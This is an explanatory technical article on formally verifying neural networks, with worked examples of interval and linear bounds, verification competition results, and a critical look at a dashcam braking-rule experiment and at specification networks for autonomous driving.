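Two families of exact methods search the possibilities systematically. One uses satisfiability modulo theories (SMT), in which a solver looks for numbers that make a logical formula true. In the procedure Xie and colleagues describe, a program translates the network and the property into one formula, negates it, and passes the result to the solver, which searches for an input that makes the negated formula true. If no such input exists, the property holds; otherwise, the solver returns one as a counterexample.

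The other family is mixed-integer programming, which finds the lowest or highest value of a quantity under linear constraints when some variables must be whole numbers. A ReLU is a straight line on either side of zero, so the program only needs a switch, equal to 0 or 1, to say which side applies. In the toy network at ε = 0.2, the first ReLU receives between 0.2 and 1.0 and always passes its input on. The second receives between −0.3 and 0.5, so it may be on or off, and the solver considers both cases:

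- If it is on, s = x1 − 3·x2 + 0.9, which is lowest at the pixel values 0.6 and 0.4, where it is 0.3.
- If it is off, s = 2·x1 − 2·x2 and the two pixels add up to at most 0.9. The lowest value is then 0.6, at 0.6 and 0.3.

The smaller of these, 0.3, is the true minimum. One undecided ReLU creates two cases, twenty create about a million, and a large image network can have thousands of undecided ReLUs. Solvers can discard many cases early, but at worst they go through them all.

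Exact search can find errors that ordinary attacks miss. Gowal and colleagues show a handwritten eight on which a strong attack, with 200 steps and 10 random restarts, found no harmful change at ε = 0.1. An exhaustive search found an altered version that the network classified as a two. They also used a mixed-integer solver to count the test images for which they could prove that no allowed change would cause an error. If the solver gave no answer within ten minutes, they tried a simpler linear version of the problem, and if that failed too, they counted the image as vulnerable.

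Interval bound propagation belongs to a different family, relaxation. The verifier replaces the exact set of possible outputs with a larger set that is easier to describe. Intervals describe a box, while other methods use shapes with slanted sides, which can fit the exact set more closely. Relaxation is sound because the larger set leaves nothing out, but the extra outputs make it incomplete.

### Intervals against a solver on sums of digits

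Manginas and colleagues measured the precision lost and the time saved by using intervals in the logical part of a system. They used the digit-addition problem because summing more digits enlarges the circuit without changing the network.

The digit network has two convolutional and two ordinary layers and reads 98% of test images correctly. Each of the 10,000 test images is used once, which gives 5,000 sums of two digits or 2,000 sums of five. The researchers compared two methods. The first carries intervals from the pixels through to the probability of each sum. The second uses intervals for the network, then passes the circuit to Gurobi, a commercial optimisation program, to find the exact range of the circuit's result. Both methods start with the same output ranges for the digit network, so any difference between their results comes from the addition.

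The results below are for ε = 0.001. The bounds on the probability of the correct sum are averages. The certified fraction is the share of test sums for which a method proves that no altered version can change the system's answer.

| Digits | Bounds, intervals throughout | Bounds, solver for the circuit | Certified fraction, intervals throughout | Certified fraction, solver for the circuit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
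| 2 | 0.871–0.982 | 0.871–0.981 | 90.60% | 90.60% |
| 3 | 0.815–0.974 | 0.815–0.972 | 86.11% | 86.17% |
| 4 | 0.763–0.965 | 0.764–0.962 | 81.21% | 81.33% |
| 5 | 0.716–0.958 | 0.731–0.928 | 76.67% | 78.31% |

With two digits, the solver and intervals certify the same fraction of sums. With five, the solver proves about 33 more of the 2,000 sums than intervals do. Both columns fall as digits are added, mostly because each added digit is another that can fail, regardless of the circuit. If single digits passed independently 95.2% of the time, pairs would pass 90.6% of the time and groups of five 78.1%, very close to the solver's figures.

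The solver was more precise than the interval method but needed far more computation. Each combination of digit count and ε had a limit of 72 hours. With ε = 0.01 and five or six digits, the solver finished no sums within the limit, and with ε = 0.001 and six digits it finished fewer than 5% of them. It could use up to 1,024 processor threads, while the interval method ran on one and finished every time.

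So for circuits of this kind, intervals lose little precision where the solver can check them. But the gap between the two methods was growing at five digits, and there is no complete solver result at six to compare against. The published comparison of precision also covers only one value of ε, and it does not measure the precision lost inside the network, because both methods use intervals there.

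The researchers tried to check the network exactly with Marabou, an SMT-based verifier. Marabou lacked several operations that the whole system needed, including softmax, so they gave it only the digit network. It averaged 314 seconds per image over 100 images, several orders of magnitude longer than intervals took for the network and the circuit together. This is good evidence that Marabou would be impractical for dashcam images, but weaker evidence about exact methods in general, because the best verifiers now start from bounds tighter than intervals and search only where those bounds fail.

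### Straight lines instead of boxes

The problem with the toy network at ε = 0.2 was that, after the first layer, the calculation no longer tracked how each value depended on the pixels. CROWN, a family of verification methods, avoids this by bounding each value between two linear formulas in the pixels instead of two fixed numbers.

A ReLU that is always on or always off is already linear. For an undecided one, the method needs a straight line above it and another below. The second ReLU in the toy network receives z = x1 + x2 − 0.9, which lies between −0.3 and 0.5. The line that joins the ReLU's values at those two ends is never below it, so

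h2 ≤ 0.625 × (z + 0.3).

Putting this into the braking score gives

s ≥ 2·(x1 − x2) − 0.625 × (x1 + x2 − 0.6) = 1.375·x1 − 2.625·x2 + 0.375.

The right-hand side is lowest at the pixel values 0.6 and 0.4, where it equals 0.15. This is positive, so the linear bound proves the case that intervals could not. It succeeds because it keeps each pixel in the formula until the end, so a pixel can't take two values at once.

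The line below the ReLU can be any line α·z with a slope α between 0 and 1, and the best slope depends on the quantity being bounded. For the highest value of s in the toy network, a slope of 0 gives a bound of 2.0 and a slope of 1 gives 1.9, the exact maximum. A version called α-CROWN adjusts these slopes automatically to make the final bounds as tight as possible.

If the bounds are still too loose, the verifier can branch. It picks an undecided ReLU, treats "on" and "off" as separate cases, and bounds each one again. In the toy network, the "on" case has a lower bound of 0.3. The "off" case has a lower bound of 0.4 over the whole box, or 0.6 if the verifier also uses the condition that the pixels must add up to 0.9 or less for the ReLU to be off. β-CROWN builds such conditions into the bounds. Unlike a search through every combination, branching stops in any case the bounds have settled.

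| Method | Lower bound on s at ε = 0.1 | Lower bound on s at ε = 0.2 | Proves braking up to an ε of about |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intervals | 0.5 | −0.1 | 0.18 |
| Linear bounds | 0.65 | 0.15 | 0.23 |
| Linear bounds and one split | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.275 |
| True minimum | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.275 |

Ladner and colleagues describe how α,β-CROWN, the verifier that won the last two competitions, combines these steps on a graphics processor. It also adds constraints that rule out impossible combinations, and for smaller networks it can pass its tightened bounds to a mixed-integer solver. α,β-CROWN is built on auto_LiRPA, the library that Manginas and colleagues used for their intervals. Manginas and colleagues name tighter bounds of this kind as future work, so their published results come from the simplest method the library offers.

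Even tighter bounds can't prove anything about an image once ε is too large. *Probabilistically Tightened Linear Relaxation-based Perturbation Analysis for Neural Network Verification* (2025) proposes accepting a very small loss of certainty in return for an estimate of how likely a violation is. This is weaker than a proof, since even a very unlikely violation is a counterexample.

### What verifiers could handle in 2026

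The yearly competition for these methods had eight teams in 2025, according to Kaulen and colleagues, and thirteen tools in 2026. The main track in 2026 had 3,373 problems. Ladner and colleagues report that α,β-CROWN solved 3,164 of them, proving 1,982 and finding counterexamples for 1,182.

SuperSimple, a deliberately simple entrant, gives an idea of what branching contributes because it never splits a problem into cases. It runs an attack, then tries CROWN and α-CROWN, and it proved 544 properties. It proved 120 on a set of malware classifiers, one fewer than the winner, but none on two harder sets of image classifiers. The comparison is uneven because the designers of those two sets had already removed the images that basic CROWN could settle, and because SuperSimple ran without a graphics processor. Agate, an unfinished tool that uses plain intervals and splits the input box into smaller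 boxes, proved 254 properties.

These are the winner's results on five sets of image networks:

| Networks | Parameters | Proved | Counterexample found | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16, photographs | 138 million | 18 | 0 | 0 |
| TinyImageNet classifier | 3.6 million | 139 | 38 | 23 |
| CIFAR-100 classifiers | 2.5–3.8 million | 127 | 33 | 40 |
| Traffic sign classifiers | 0.9–1.8 million | 0 | 36 | 9 |
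| Small vision transformers | about 70,000 | 123 | 0 | 77 |

Network size alone doesn't determine what a verifier can prove. VGG-16 has 138 million parameters and takes 150,528 input numbers, and α,β-CROWN proved all 18 of its properties. But some of those properties allow only a single pixel to change, which leaves most of the ReLUs fixed. The transformers are about two thousand times smaller, but they contain operations harder to bound than a ReLU, and every pixel may change by one brightness step. Another tool, ACT, reported proofs for all 200 transformer problems. That result is hard to assess because the designers had removed almost all the cases with known counterexamples, so the set would not reveal a verifier that reports false proofs.

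The results closest to driving are mixed. α,β-CROWN proved 66 of 72 properties of the competition's small object detector. No tool proved any of the 45 traffic sign properties, and at least 36 of them cannot be proved because they have counterexamples. The traffic sign classifiers restrict most of their weights to +1 or −1 to save computing power, and the permitted changes go up to 15 brightness steps. Several tools settled all six problems on an aerospace network with 1.2 million inputs, but all six had counterexamples, so the result doesn't show that proofs are feasible at that size.

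Even networks trained to be easy to verify can take a long time to check. In one set of six such networks, α,β-CROWN failed to finish 2,994 of 60,000 properties within the limit of 1,000 seconds each. The competition used 60 properties from that set, many chosen for difficulty, and the winner solved 38.

The runner-up, Vibecheck, solved 3,108 problems with no incorrect results. Its developers wrote it over two months with Claude Code, an AI programming tool. The absence of incorrect results is encouraging, but it doesn't prove that the code is sound. As a longer-term goal, Ladner and colleagues want to require verifiers to produce a proof whenever they report that a property holds, so that a separate program can check the result.

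## What did the test on dashcam footage find?

Manginas and colleagues ran their check on 628 dashcam images at five perturbation radii. They proved the property for almost 97% of the images at the smallest radius, but for none at the largest. Even the largest radius allows only changes far too small for a person to see, and probably smaller than the smallest change an ordinary image file can record.

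### The ROAD-R videos

The images come from *ROAD-R* (Giunchiglia, Stoian and colleagues, 2022), a public dataset of driving videos. *ROAD-R* added logical requirements to *ROAD* (2021), which has 22 videos of about eight minutes each from the Oxford RobotCar dataset. Annotators had drawn boxes around road users and traffic lights in the frames and given each box labels from a set of 41, covering 10 kinds of agent, 19 actions and 12 locations.

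Giunchiglia and colleagues wrote 243 requirements by hand. Of these, 214 prevent two labels from applying together, so a traffic light cannot be both red and green. Others link actions to agents. For example, anything crossing the road must be a pedestrian or a cyclist. The 41 labels allow about 2.2 trillion combinations, of which about 5 million meet the requirements. The researchers dropped any requirement that the human labels violated, even "nothing moves towards and away from the vehicle at once", which failed only because of labelling errors. They also left out rules about how people should behave, such as using pedestrian crossings, because people break them.

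The braking rule therefore differs from the requirements in ROAD-R, which each limit what can be true of a single box. It concerns what the vehicle should do given everything in the frame.

Giunchiglia and colleagues tested six detectors that were among the best at the time. Whatever threshold the researchers set for counting a label as present, more than 90% of the detectors' predictions broke at least one requirement, and at a threshold of 0.9, 99% did. Some of these failures are probably less serious than they sound. For example, every box must have an agent, and at the 0.9 threshold a detector breaks this requirement if it gives no agent a probability above 0.9. At low thresholds, the more likely problem is that detectors assign too many labels, some of which exclude each other.

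The researchers tried penalising violations during training and correcting the predictions afterwards. Using both on one detector raised its accuracy score from 30.78 to 31.81 out of 100 and removed every violation. A similar correction for the two driving networks would be a single instruction that replaces "accelerate" with "brake" whenever the object detector reports a red light or a car. The rounded version of the braking rule would then hold for every image, with no need for a proof, but the vehicle would still drive on if the detector missed the light.

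### From 22 videos to 3,143 images

Manginas and colleagues took a frame every two seconds and kept only those whose labels already satisfied the braking rule. In these frames, the vehicle was either moving forward with no red light in the frame and no car stopped in front, or standing still with a red light or a stopped car in front. This gave 3,143 colour images of 240 × 320 pixels. Since 22 eight-minute videos would yield about 5,300 frames, the selection removed roughly 40% of them.

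Each image has four yes-or-no labels: red light, car in front, stop and move forward. The last two stand in for "brake" and "accelerate", though their meanings are substantially different. The selection excludes images that show a red light while the Oxford car is moving forward, which removes those where it is slowing down for the light. In every remaining image of a red light, the car has already stopped. The action selector therefore learned to recognise scenes in which the car was stationary rather than scenes in which it had to start braking.

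The selection also excludes frames in which the vehicle stopped for another reason, such as a pedestrian, although the braking rule permits stopping on a clear road. In the remaining images, the vehicle is stationary exactly when there is a red light or a stopped car. The two networks therefore learn to distinguish nearly the same two groups of images, which probably makes their outputs agree more often than they would on the full footage.

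The researchers trained the networks separately on 80% of the images, in the ordinary way, without perturbations. On the remaining 20%, the object detector was 97.2% accurate and the action selector 96.3%. These figures may be too high, because Manginas and colleagues describe splitting the data by frame rather than by video. A car that waits half a minute at a red light produces 15 almost identical frames, and a random split would put some of them in the training set and others in the test set.

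### The certified fractions

The table gives the results from the February 2025 preprint. The image counts are inferred from the percentages, which fit a test set of 628 images. The second column assumes that pixel values run from 0 to 1, so one grey level (one brightness step in an 8-bit image) is 1/255.

| Perturbation radius ε | Size in grey levels | Certified fraction | Images proved | Seconds per image |
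|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.00001 | 0.003 | 96.82% | 608 | 0.091 |
| 0.00005 | 0.013 | 92.68% | 582 | 0.092 |
| 0.0001 | 0.026 | 82.64% | 519 | 0.091 |
| 0.0005 | 0.13 | 6.21% | 39 | 0.092 |
| 0.001 | 0.26 | 0.00% | 0 | 0.092 |

Checking the whole test set takes less than a minute at any radius, because interval bound propagation performs the same steps whatever the size of the box. This clearly meets the method's main aim of speed.

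The 20 images that fail at the smallest radius may well fail without any alteration. Manginas and colleagues do not give the fraction that fail at ε = 0, but the accuracy figures allow a rough estimate. The rule is broken if the action selector drives on at a real hazard that the object detector has seen, or if the detector reports a false hazard while the selector correctly drives on. An unnecessary stop by the selector or a red light missed by the detector does not break the rule as long as the other network is right. If the accuracies count whole images, the selector made about 23 mistakes and the detector about 18. If half of each network's mistakes broke the rule and they fell on different images, about 20 images would fail without any alteration.

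The number of images proved drops from 519 at ε = 0.0001 to 39 at ε = 0.0005. The output ranges widen roughly in proportion to ε, so they are about five times wider at the larger value. Most of the images evidently had enough margin for the narrower ranges but not for the wider ones.

The researchers also combined intervals for the networks with an exact solver for the circuit, but left out the results because they were nearly identical. They attribute this to the circuit's small size compared with the networks, where most of the imprecision builds up. Another reason is that each output appears only once in the polynomial they print, so intervals already give its exact limits for any set of output ranges, and a solver cannot improve on them. The rearranged formula from the previous section could still do better, because it accounts for the two action probabilities adding up to 1.

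### Less than one grey level

Manginas and colleagues do not state how they scaled the pixel values. If they used the common range from 0 to 1, the largest radius, 0.001, would be about a quarter of a grey level. With other common choices it would be smaller, about an eighth of a grey level on a scale from −1 to 1 and a thousandth of a grey level on the original scale from 0 to 255.

An 8-bit file stores only whole grey levels, so if every value has to stay within a quarter of a level of the original, the only 8-bit image in the box is the original. None of the five radii therefore covers a second photograph that a camera could have saved at this size. The boxes do contain other inputs the networks could receive, for instance if a program shrinks a larger frame without rounding. If the program averages sixteen stored pixels into one, changing one of them by one level changes the average by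 a sixteenth of a level. But the radii are much too small to cover ordinary camera noise, let alone blur or a change of brightness.

Studies of attacks on images use much larger pixel changes. In *NeuroShield* (2026), for example, the attacks on traffic-sign classifiers can change every pixel value by up to 8 grey levels. That is about 31 times the largest radius in the driving test and more than 300 times the largest radius at which most of the dashcam images passed.

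### Loose bounds or fragile networks

A certified fraction of 0% means that the lower bound on the satisfaction probability was 0.5 or less for all 628 images. The rule may still hold near some of them. For any one image, the original may already fail, some altered version in the box may fail, or the rule may hold throughout the box with bounds too loose to show it.

There is good reason to suspect that the bounds are too loose for the driving networks. The same interval method certified about 91% of two-digit sums at ε = 0.001, but the driving networks are deeper than the digit network and take much larger images, so their ranges can widen more.

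The networks could also be fragile, because an attacker may change all 230,400 values at once, each in the most harmful direction, and tiny changes can add up. Suppose that raising one value by 1 would move the action selector's score by 0.01 on average. Changing every value by 0.001 could then move the score by about 2.3 (230,400 × 0.01 × 0.001), enough to lower a 90% probability of braking to below 50%.

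An adversarial attack would help to decide between these explanations, but Manginas and colleagues report none. It would be easy to run, because the networks and the circuit form one calculation from pixels to satisfaction probability, and standard attack programs can use its gradient to search for images that lower that probability. The share of images for which the rule holds throughout the box must lie between the certified fraction and the share that survives the attack. Papers on certified accuracy often report both numbers, as *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (2026) does. At ε = 0.001 the driving test gives only the lower limit, which is zero. If an attack broke the rule on 5% of the images, loose bounds would remain the likely explanation for most of the others. If it broke the rule on 90%, the networks would be fragile, and even a perfect verifier could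 certify at most 10% of the images.

Tighter verifiers would raise the lower limit, though by how much is uncertain. These are slower, but only the images that intervals leave undecided would need them, which is 109 of the 628 at ε = 0.0001. The probabilistic method in *Probabilistically Tightened Linear Relaxation-based Perturbation Analysis for Neural Network Verification* extended the radius by a factor of up to 3.31 over related work, with at least 99% confidence instead of certainty. The same factor here would extend the result for the 519 images from ε = 0.0001 to about 0.00033, which is less than a tenth of a grey level. Reaching one whole grey level would take a factor of 39.

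### Training networks to be provable

As a remedy, Manginas and colleagues propose certified training, which makes the verifier's bounds part of the network's training objective. They expect this to increase the provable radius substantially, but they did not try it.

In ordinary training, a program adjusts the weights to reduce the loss, a number that measures how wrong the network's output is for each training image. To make the network reliable throughout a box, the program should instead reduce the worst loss in the box:

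choose the weights that minimise the average, over all training images x, of the highest loss at any x′ within ε of x.

Finding that highest loss exactly is too slow for large networks, so researchers approximate it. In adversarial training, an attack looks for an x′ with a high loss, and the network trains on what it finds. The attack can miss the worst case, so the true maximum may be higher. In certified training, a verifier bounds the output scores, and the program computes the loss from the least favourable scores within those bounds. This loss is never below the true maximum, and reducing it brings the verifier closer to a proof.

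The toy network from the previous section shows the effect. At ε = 0.2, intervals put the lower bound on its braking score, 2·h1 − h2, at 2 × 0.2 − 0.5 = −0.1, so they couldn't prove that the vehicle brakes. If training weakens the second weight from −1 to −0.5, the lower bound becomes 0.4 − 0.25 = 0.15, and intervals can now prove it. However, the change can make the network less accurate on other scenes if it relied on h2 to recognise them.

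Intervals are among the loosest bounds available, yet *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training* (2026) reports that methods using them currently give the best results, which it calls perhaps surprising. This is probably because the network adapts during training until the intervals fit it well. One successful variant, SABR, propagates smaller boxes than the one it is meant to protect. According to *Compression Aware Certified Training* (2025), smaller boxes accumulate less error and restrict the network less, which improves both ordinary and certified accuracy. The smaller boxes don't guarantee anything about the full box, but this isn't a problem as long as a sound verifier checks the finished network on the full box.

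### The price in accuracy

Certified training usually lowers accuracy on unaltered images somewhat. One cause is that the bounds are loose, so the network must also withstand combinations of values that no image produces. A second cause would remain even with perfect bounds. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) presents a theorem that, for some kinds of data, the most accurate classifier relies on many weak clues that every robust classifier has to ignore.

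As an example with invented numbers, suppose an image contains 1,000 weak clues and one strong clue that is right 90% of the time. Each weak clue is a number that averages 0.1 when the car should stop and −0.1 when it should go, with random noise of size 1. One weak clue is almost useless, but the average of all 1,000 has noise of only about 0.03, so it gives the right answer more than 99.9% of the time. An attacker who can shift every weak clue by 0.2 reverses that average. A classifier that has to withstand the attack can use only the strong clue, so its accuracy falls to 90%.

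The size of the loss depends on the data, the radius and the training method, and comparisons between methods have been unreliable. *CTBENCH* (2024) reran many of these methods, tuning each with equal care. Almost all did better than originally reported, and the advantage of the newer methods shrank considerably. Recent work, including *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* and *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* (2026), tries to reduce the loss by training a network to learn from a "teacher" network that withstands attacks.

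The images in these experiments are much smaller than the dashcam frames. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* uses the three usual datasets: handwritten digits, CIFAR-10 (32 × 32 colour pictures) and TinyImageNet (64 × 64). A dashcam frame has about 19 times as many input values as a TinyImageNet picture. But TinyImageNet has 200 categories, while the driving networks deal with two hazards and two actions, so the loss of accuracy on one task is a poor guide to the loss on the other.

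If developers trained the driving networks to raise the lower bound on the probability of satisfying the rule, they would also have to keep rewarding correct labels. Otherwise, the action selector could learn to always brake, which satisfies the rule perfectly.

Other methods already give certificates for larger images. *Certified Robustness from Approximate Gaussian Mixture Structures in Pretrained Latent Spaces* (2026) reports competitive certified accuracy on ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs, with a method that runs 9 to 12 times faster than the leading methods based on diffusion models. Its radii on benchmark images are 0.25, 0.5 and 1.0. These are probably Euclidean distances (the square root of the sum of the squared changes), since a limit of 1.0 per pixel on a scale from 0 to 1 would admit every possible image. If so, a certificate with a radius of 0.5 would cover the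 whole of the largest box that Manginas and colleagues tried in the driving test, because changing all 230,400 values by 0.001 gives a distance of 0.001 × √230,400 = 0.48. But the ImageNet certificates concern a single label, so someone would have to adapt the method to a rule that connects two networks.

### Follow-up work

No other group appears to have published a repeat of the driving experiment. In their September 2025 abstract, Manginas and colleagues still present the experiment as a demonstration on large inputs, but they no longer mention large networks, as they did in the February abstract. EVENFLOW, an EU-funded research project, lists a public code repository named "nesy-verification", which may help others rerun the method.

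*NeuroShield*, a paper on a related subject, uses symbolic rules when training traffic-sign classifiers. It reports accuracy under attack 17 to 18% higher than with adversarial training alone, with no loss of accuracy on clean images. These results come from tests against particular attacks and are not proofs.

*ROAD-Waymo* (2024) adds labels for road users, actions and locations to videos from the American Waymo Open dataset. Researchers could train the two networks on the Oxford videos and test them on the American ones, which would also remove the doubt about whether the training and test sets share nearly identical frames.

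## Does passing the check mean the car brakes at a real red light?

Passing the check does not mean the car brakes at a real red light. Manginas and colleagues calculate the satisfaction probability p from the outputs of two networks, the object detector and the action selector, without comparing either output with the road. An image passes when the two outputs agree closely enough, even if both are wrong.

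### When both networks are wrong

The simplified formula for the braking rule, p = 1 − accelerate × P(red or car), gives the scores below. Suppose there really is a red light ahead and no car in every row.

| Networks' behaviour | Red | Car | Accelerate | P(red or car) | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both miss the light | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.98 | 0.040 | 0.961 |
| Detector unsure, vehicle certain to accelerate | 0.4 | 0.1 | 1 | 0.46 | 0.54 |
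| Detector fairly sure, vehicle likely to accelerate | 0.7 | 0 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.51 |
| Vehicle always brakes | any | any | 0 | any | 1 |

All four pass. The first score, 0.961, is far above the 0.724 in the earlier worked example, where the detector found the hazards and the vehicle would probably brake. With such a wide margin, a verifier might well prove the property for the whole box around the image, and the proof would be correct even though the car would run the light.

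In the second row, the vehicle accelerates although the detector gives a 46% chance that there is something to brake for. This passes because the pass mark is 0.5, so a vehicle that is certain to accelerate passes whenever that chance is below one half. In the third row, the detector gives a red light a probability of 0.7, and the vehicle accelerates with probability 0.7. The probability of breaking the rule is therefore 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49, and the image passes. Yet if the detector's output and the vehicle's action were each rounded to the more probable option, the car would accelerate at a red light, which breaks the rule.

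A pass mark of 0.9 would reject the second and third rows and keep the first. Raising the mark removes low-confidence cases, but two networks that are both wrong with high confidence can still pass any mark below 1.

The vehicle that always brakes gets a perfect score on every image at every ε. It stops at red lights, but also on an empty motorway. A detector that never reports a hazard also produces a perfect score, since p is then 1 whatever the action selector does.

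The check catches a mistake that only the action selector makes. If the detector gives the red light 0.95 and the action selector gives accelerating 0.95, p is about 0.10 and the image fails. The value of a pass therefore depends on how often both networks fail on the same image. On the dashcam test images, the detector made about 18 mistakes and the action selector about 23. Both would be wrong on less than one image on average if their mistakes were independent, and on about 18 if the mistakes overlapped as much as possible. Manginas and colleagues do not report the overlap. It is probably larger than it would be if the mistakes were independent, because both networks receive the same pixels and were trained on the same collection of frames, and glare that hides a light from one may hide it from the other.

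### Using a human label

The most direct repair is to take the detector out of the rule and put a person's answer in its place. If someone has labelled an image as showing a red light, P(red or car) is 1, and the formula shrinks to p = 1 − accelerate, which is the probability of braking. The property to prove about a labelled image x becomes

brake(x′) > 0.5 for every x′ in which no value differs from x by more than ε.

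Under this property, the first three rows of the table score 0.02, 0 and 0.3, and all fail, but the vehicle that always brakes still passes. Catching it requires a second property, under which the value for accelerating must stay above 0.5 on images labelled as clear. This second property is harder to defend as a safety rule, because a vehicle may have to brake for a pedestrian even when there is no red light or stopped car.

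Both properties involve only the action selector, so a verifier has to bound only one network instead of two. The dashcam images already have the necessary labels, and Manginas and colleagues could have run this test with the same software, but they report only the test on the combined rule.

The method assumes that the label is correct and that a red light in the frame applies to the car's lane. The light may be for another lane, but the selection of dashcam frames hides this problem because it drops every frame in which the car drove on with a red light in view. The method also assumes that the altered image still shows a red light, which is a safe assumption for small ε.

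The check's main weakness is that the property it verifies is "local", which Xie and colleagues define as concerning only the surroundings of an input chosen in advance. A proof about a labelled photograph of one junction in Oxford gives no information about the next junction. At the tiny radii in the driving test, the proof also adds little to running the network once on the original photograph.

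### A second network as the definition of a red light

A property is "global" if it covers all possible inputs. One example is "whenever an image shows a stop sign, the vehicle decelerates." Nobody can write the condition "an image shows a stop sign" as a formula over pixels. Xie and colleagues remark that if somebody could, machine learning would be unnecessary, because the formula itself would serve as the detector. They instead train a separate network, called a specification network, to recognize stop signs, and use its output as the condition.

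Their example has a driving network f, which turns a camera image into "left", "right", "accelerate" or "decelerate", and a specification network g, which answers "yes" or "no" to whether the image contains a stop sign. In their notation the property is

{x₁ = x₂}

y₁ ← f(x₁) ∧ y₂ ← g(x₂)

{y₂ = yes → y₁ = decelerate}.

The first line is the pre-condition, which here requires both networks to receive the same image. The middle line runs the networks and stores their outputs (∧ means "and"). The last line is the post-condition, which must hold after the networks run. Xie and colleagues borrowed this layout from Hoare logic, a 1969 method for proving that ordinary programs are correct.

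To check the property, their program follows the SMT procedure described earlier, but puts both networks into one formula. Every neuron gets a variable X for its output and a helper variable Y for the weighted sum of its inputs, and a ReLU becomes

(Y ≤ 0 → X = 0) and (Y > 0 → X = Y).

The solver, a modified version of Marabou, then looks for an image on which g answers "yes" and f does not decelerate. (The theorem as printed has the property hold when the negated formula is "satisfiable", an evident slip for "unsatisfiable".)

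In a made-up example with a single input, let r be the redness of the brightest spot in the image, from 0 to 1. If g answers "yes" when r is above 0.6 and f decelerates when r is above 0.5, the property holds, since every r above 0.6 is also above 0.5. If f decelerates only above 0.7, the solver can return r = 0.65 as a counterexample. If a dirty red lamp has a redness of 0.4, g doesn't answer "yes" and f doesn't decelerate under either threshold, but the proof for the 0.5 threshold is still valid.

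Xie and colleagues gave the stop-sign property as an illustration and did not test it on a driving network. Their experiments used a simplified version in which f only classifies the sign, and must assign an image to a certain class whenever g recognises it as belonging to that class. They took ten of the 43 kinds of German traffic sign and shrank the pictures to 16 × 16 pixels to keep the computation manageable. Each network received 256 numbers, one per pixel, so it had no colour information. The sign classifiers had three hidden layers of 12 neurons, and the specification networks had three layers of five. The solver proved the property for all 50 pairs of networks, five for each sign.

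The same property failed on handwritten digits, where the solver found a counterexample in every case except one, which timed out. These failures are unsurprising because Xie and colleagues had not trained any of the networks to satisfy the property. The successes are harder to explain, because the property covers every possible input, including random static, and two separately trained networks would have to agree even there. Xie and colleagues suspect that the low resolution of the sign images explains them. Another possibility is that some specification networks never answer "yes", which would make the property true of any classifier. A small network trained to pick out one rare class can score well by always answering "no". Running the solver once more for each pair, to search for any image to which g answers "yes", would settle this.

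Static is a problem for global properties in general, because a counterexample that looks like noise is of little use to a developer. Xie and colleagues also tried an autoencoder as the specification network. An autoencoder is a network trained to reproduce its input, and it usually does this poorly for images unlike its training data. They required a digit classifier to be confident only on images that the autoencoder reproduced closely. The counterexamples then looked like digits, whereas without the autoencoder none resembled the original data.

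### Reading the scene from late layers

Two complete networks make a large formula, and a camera network may have millions of neurons. *Towards Safety Verification of Direct Perception Neural Networks* (2019) describes a way to leave most of those neurons out of the formula. The researchers examined a network that Audi developed as a backup to the main system. It takes a camera image and suggests the next point for the car to steer towards. They wanted to prove statements such as "if the road bends strongly to the right, the network never suggests steering far to the left".

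A right-hand bend is as hard to define in terms of pixels as a red light. The researchers trained a small classifier, called an input property characterizer, to recognise such bends from labelled examples. Its inputs are the values in one of the last layers of the steering network instead of the image. The verifier analyses only what comes after that layer. It searches for a combination of layer values that the characterizer classifies as a right-hand bend but for which the network suggests steering left. Every image produces some combination of values at that layer, so if no combination leads to this result, no image can.

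Allowing every combination is too cautious, because most of them never occur. Computing bounds from the pixels onwards, as interval bound propagation does, helps somewhat, but the researchers found that it still admitted images without any texture, which engineers reject as unrealistic. They chose an assume-guarantee argument, which has these steps:

1. Run the network on all the training images and record the lowest and highest value of every neuron in the chosen layer.
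2. Assume that these ranges also hold on the road.
3. Prove that no values within the ranges are bad.
4. While the car is driving, check each image's values against the ranges and raise a warning if any value falls outside.

The proof holds only if the condition in step 2 is met, and the monitor in step 4 shows when it isn't. The simple ranges were often too loose, so the researchers sometimes also recorded the range of the difference between neighbouring neurons' values, which rules out many combinations of values that the separate ranges allow.

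Using images from a stretch of the German A9 motorway, they proved that, on this condition, the network never suggests steering far left when the road bends right. They could not prove that it never suggests steering straight on in a right-hand bend, a more important result because that mistake is more likely. They suspected that the proof failed because of a limitation of the network itself.

Some characterizers could not be trained. The one for traffic in the adjacent lanes did little better than chance. The researchers' explanation is that a network discards information irrelevant to its output as it goes, so the last layers of a steering network may contain nothing about the next lane. Similarly, the late layers of an action selector may record that the car has to stop but not whether the reason is a red light or another car, which would make a characterizer for red lights unreliable.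 A failure to train one would still be informative, because if those layers held no information about traffic lights, the selector's action could not depend on the lights, however accurate it was on recorded images.

The basic argument holds only if a characterizer that makes no errors on its training data makes none anywhere else. The harmful error is failing to recognise a bend, because the proof then leaves that image out. The researchers therefore replace the full guarantee with a statistical one, which is reduced by the probability of such an image and holds only if the network's outputs for the training images are also safe. That probability can sound small when it is given as a share of all images. If one image in ten shows a red light and the characterizer misses 5% of those, the proof leaves out 0.5% of all images, but that is one in twenty of the images with a red light.

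### Who checks the specification network?

Both methods prove only that the car brakes whenever g detects a red light, so the proof applies to real red lights only if g detects them correctly. Verifying g would require a definition of a red light, which g was supposed to provide. If a third network checked g, that network would need to be verified too.

Xie and colleagues advise developers to train the specification network on different data from the network under test, and preferably to give it a different architecture and training settings, so that the two are less likely to share systematic errors. The dashcam system does poorly by this standard. Its object detector plays much the same part in the braking rule as a specification network does in the stop-sign property, but it shares its training frames with the network under test and has the same kinds of layers.

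Xie and colleagues also suggest that researchers could share specification networks publicly, as they do with standard datasets, and that regulators or inspection bodies such as Germany's TÜV could issue reference networks. A reference network can still be wrong, but one organisation could test it far more thoroughly than each manufacturer could test its own, and manufacturers could not adjust it to suit their cars.

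The regress ends in measurement. Suppose a verifier has proved that the car brakes for every image on which g detects a red light. The car can then fail to brake only at red lights that g misses, so

share of red lights at which the car does not brake ≤ share of red lights that g misses.

Testers can estimate the right-hand side from labelled photographs. If g detects the light in all of 3,000 independently chosen images of red lights, they can be 95% confident that it misses fewer than one in a thousand in similar conditions. An estimate from clear days, for example, doesn't carry over to fog.

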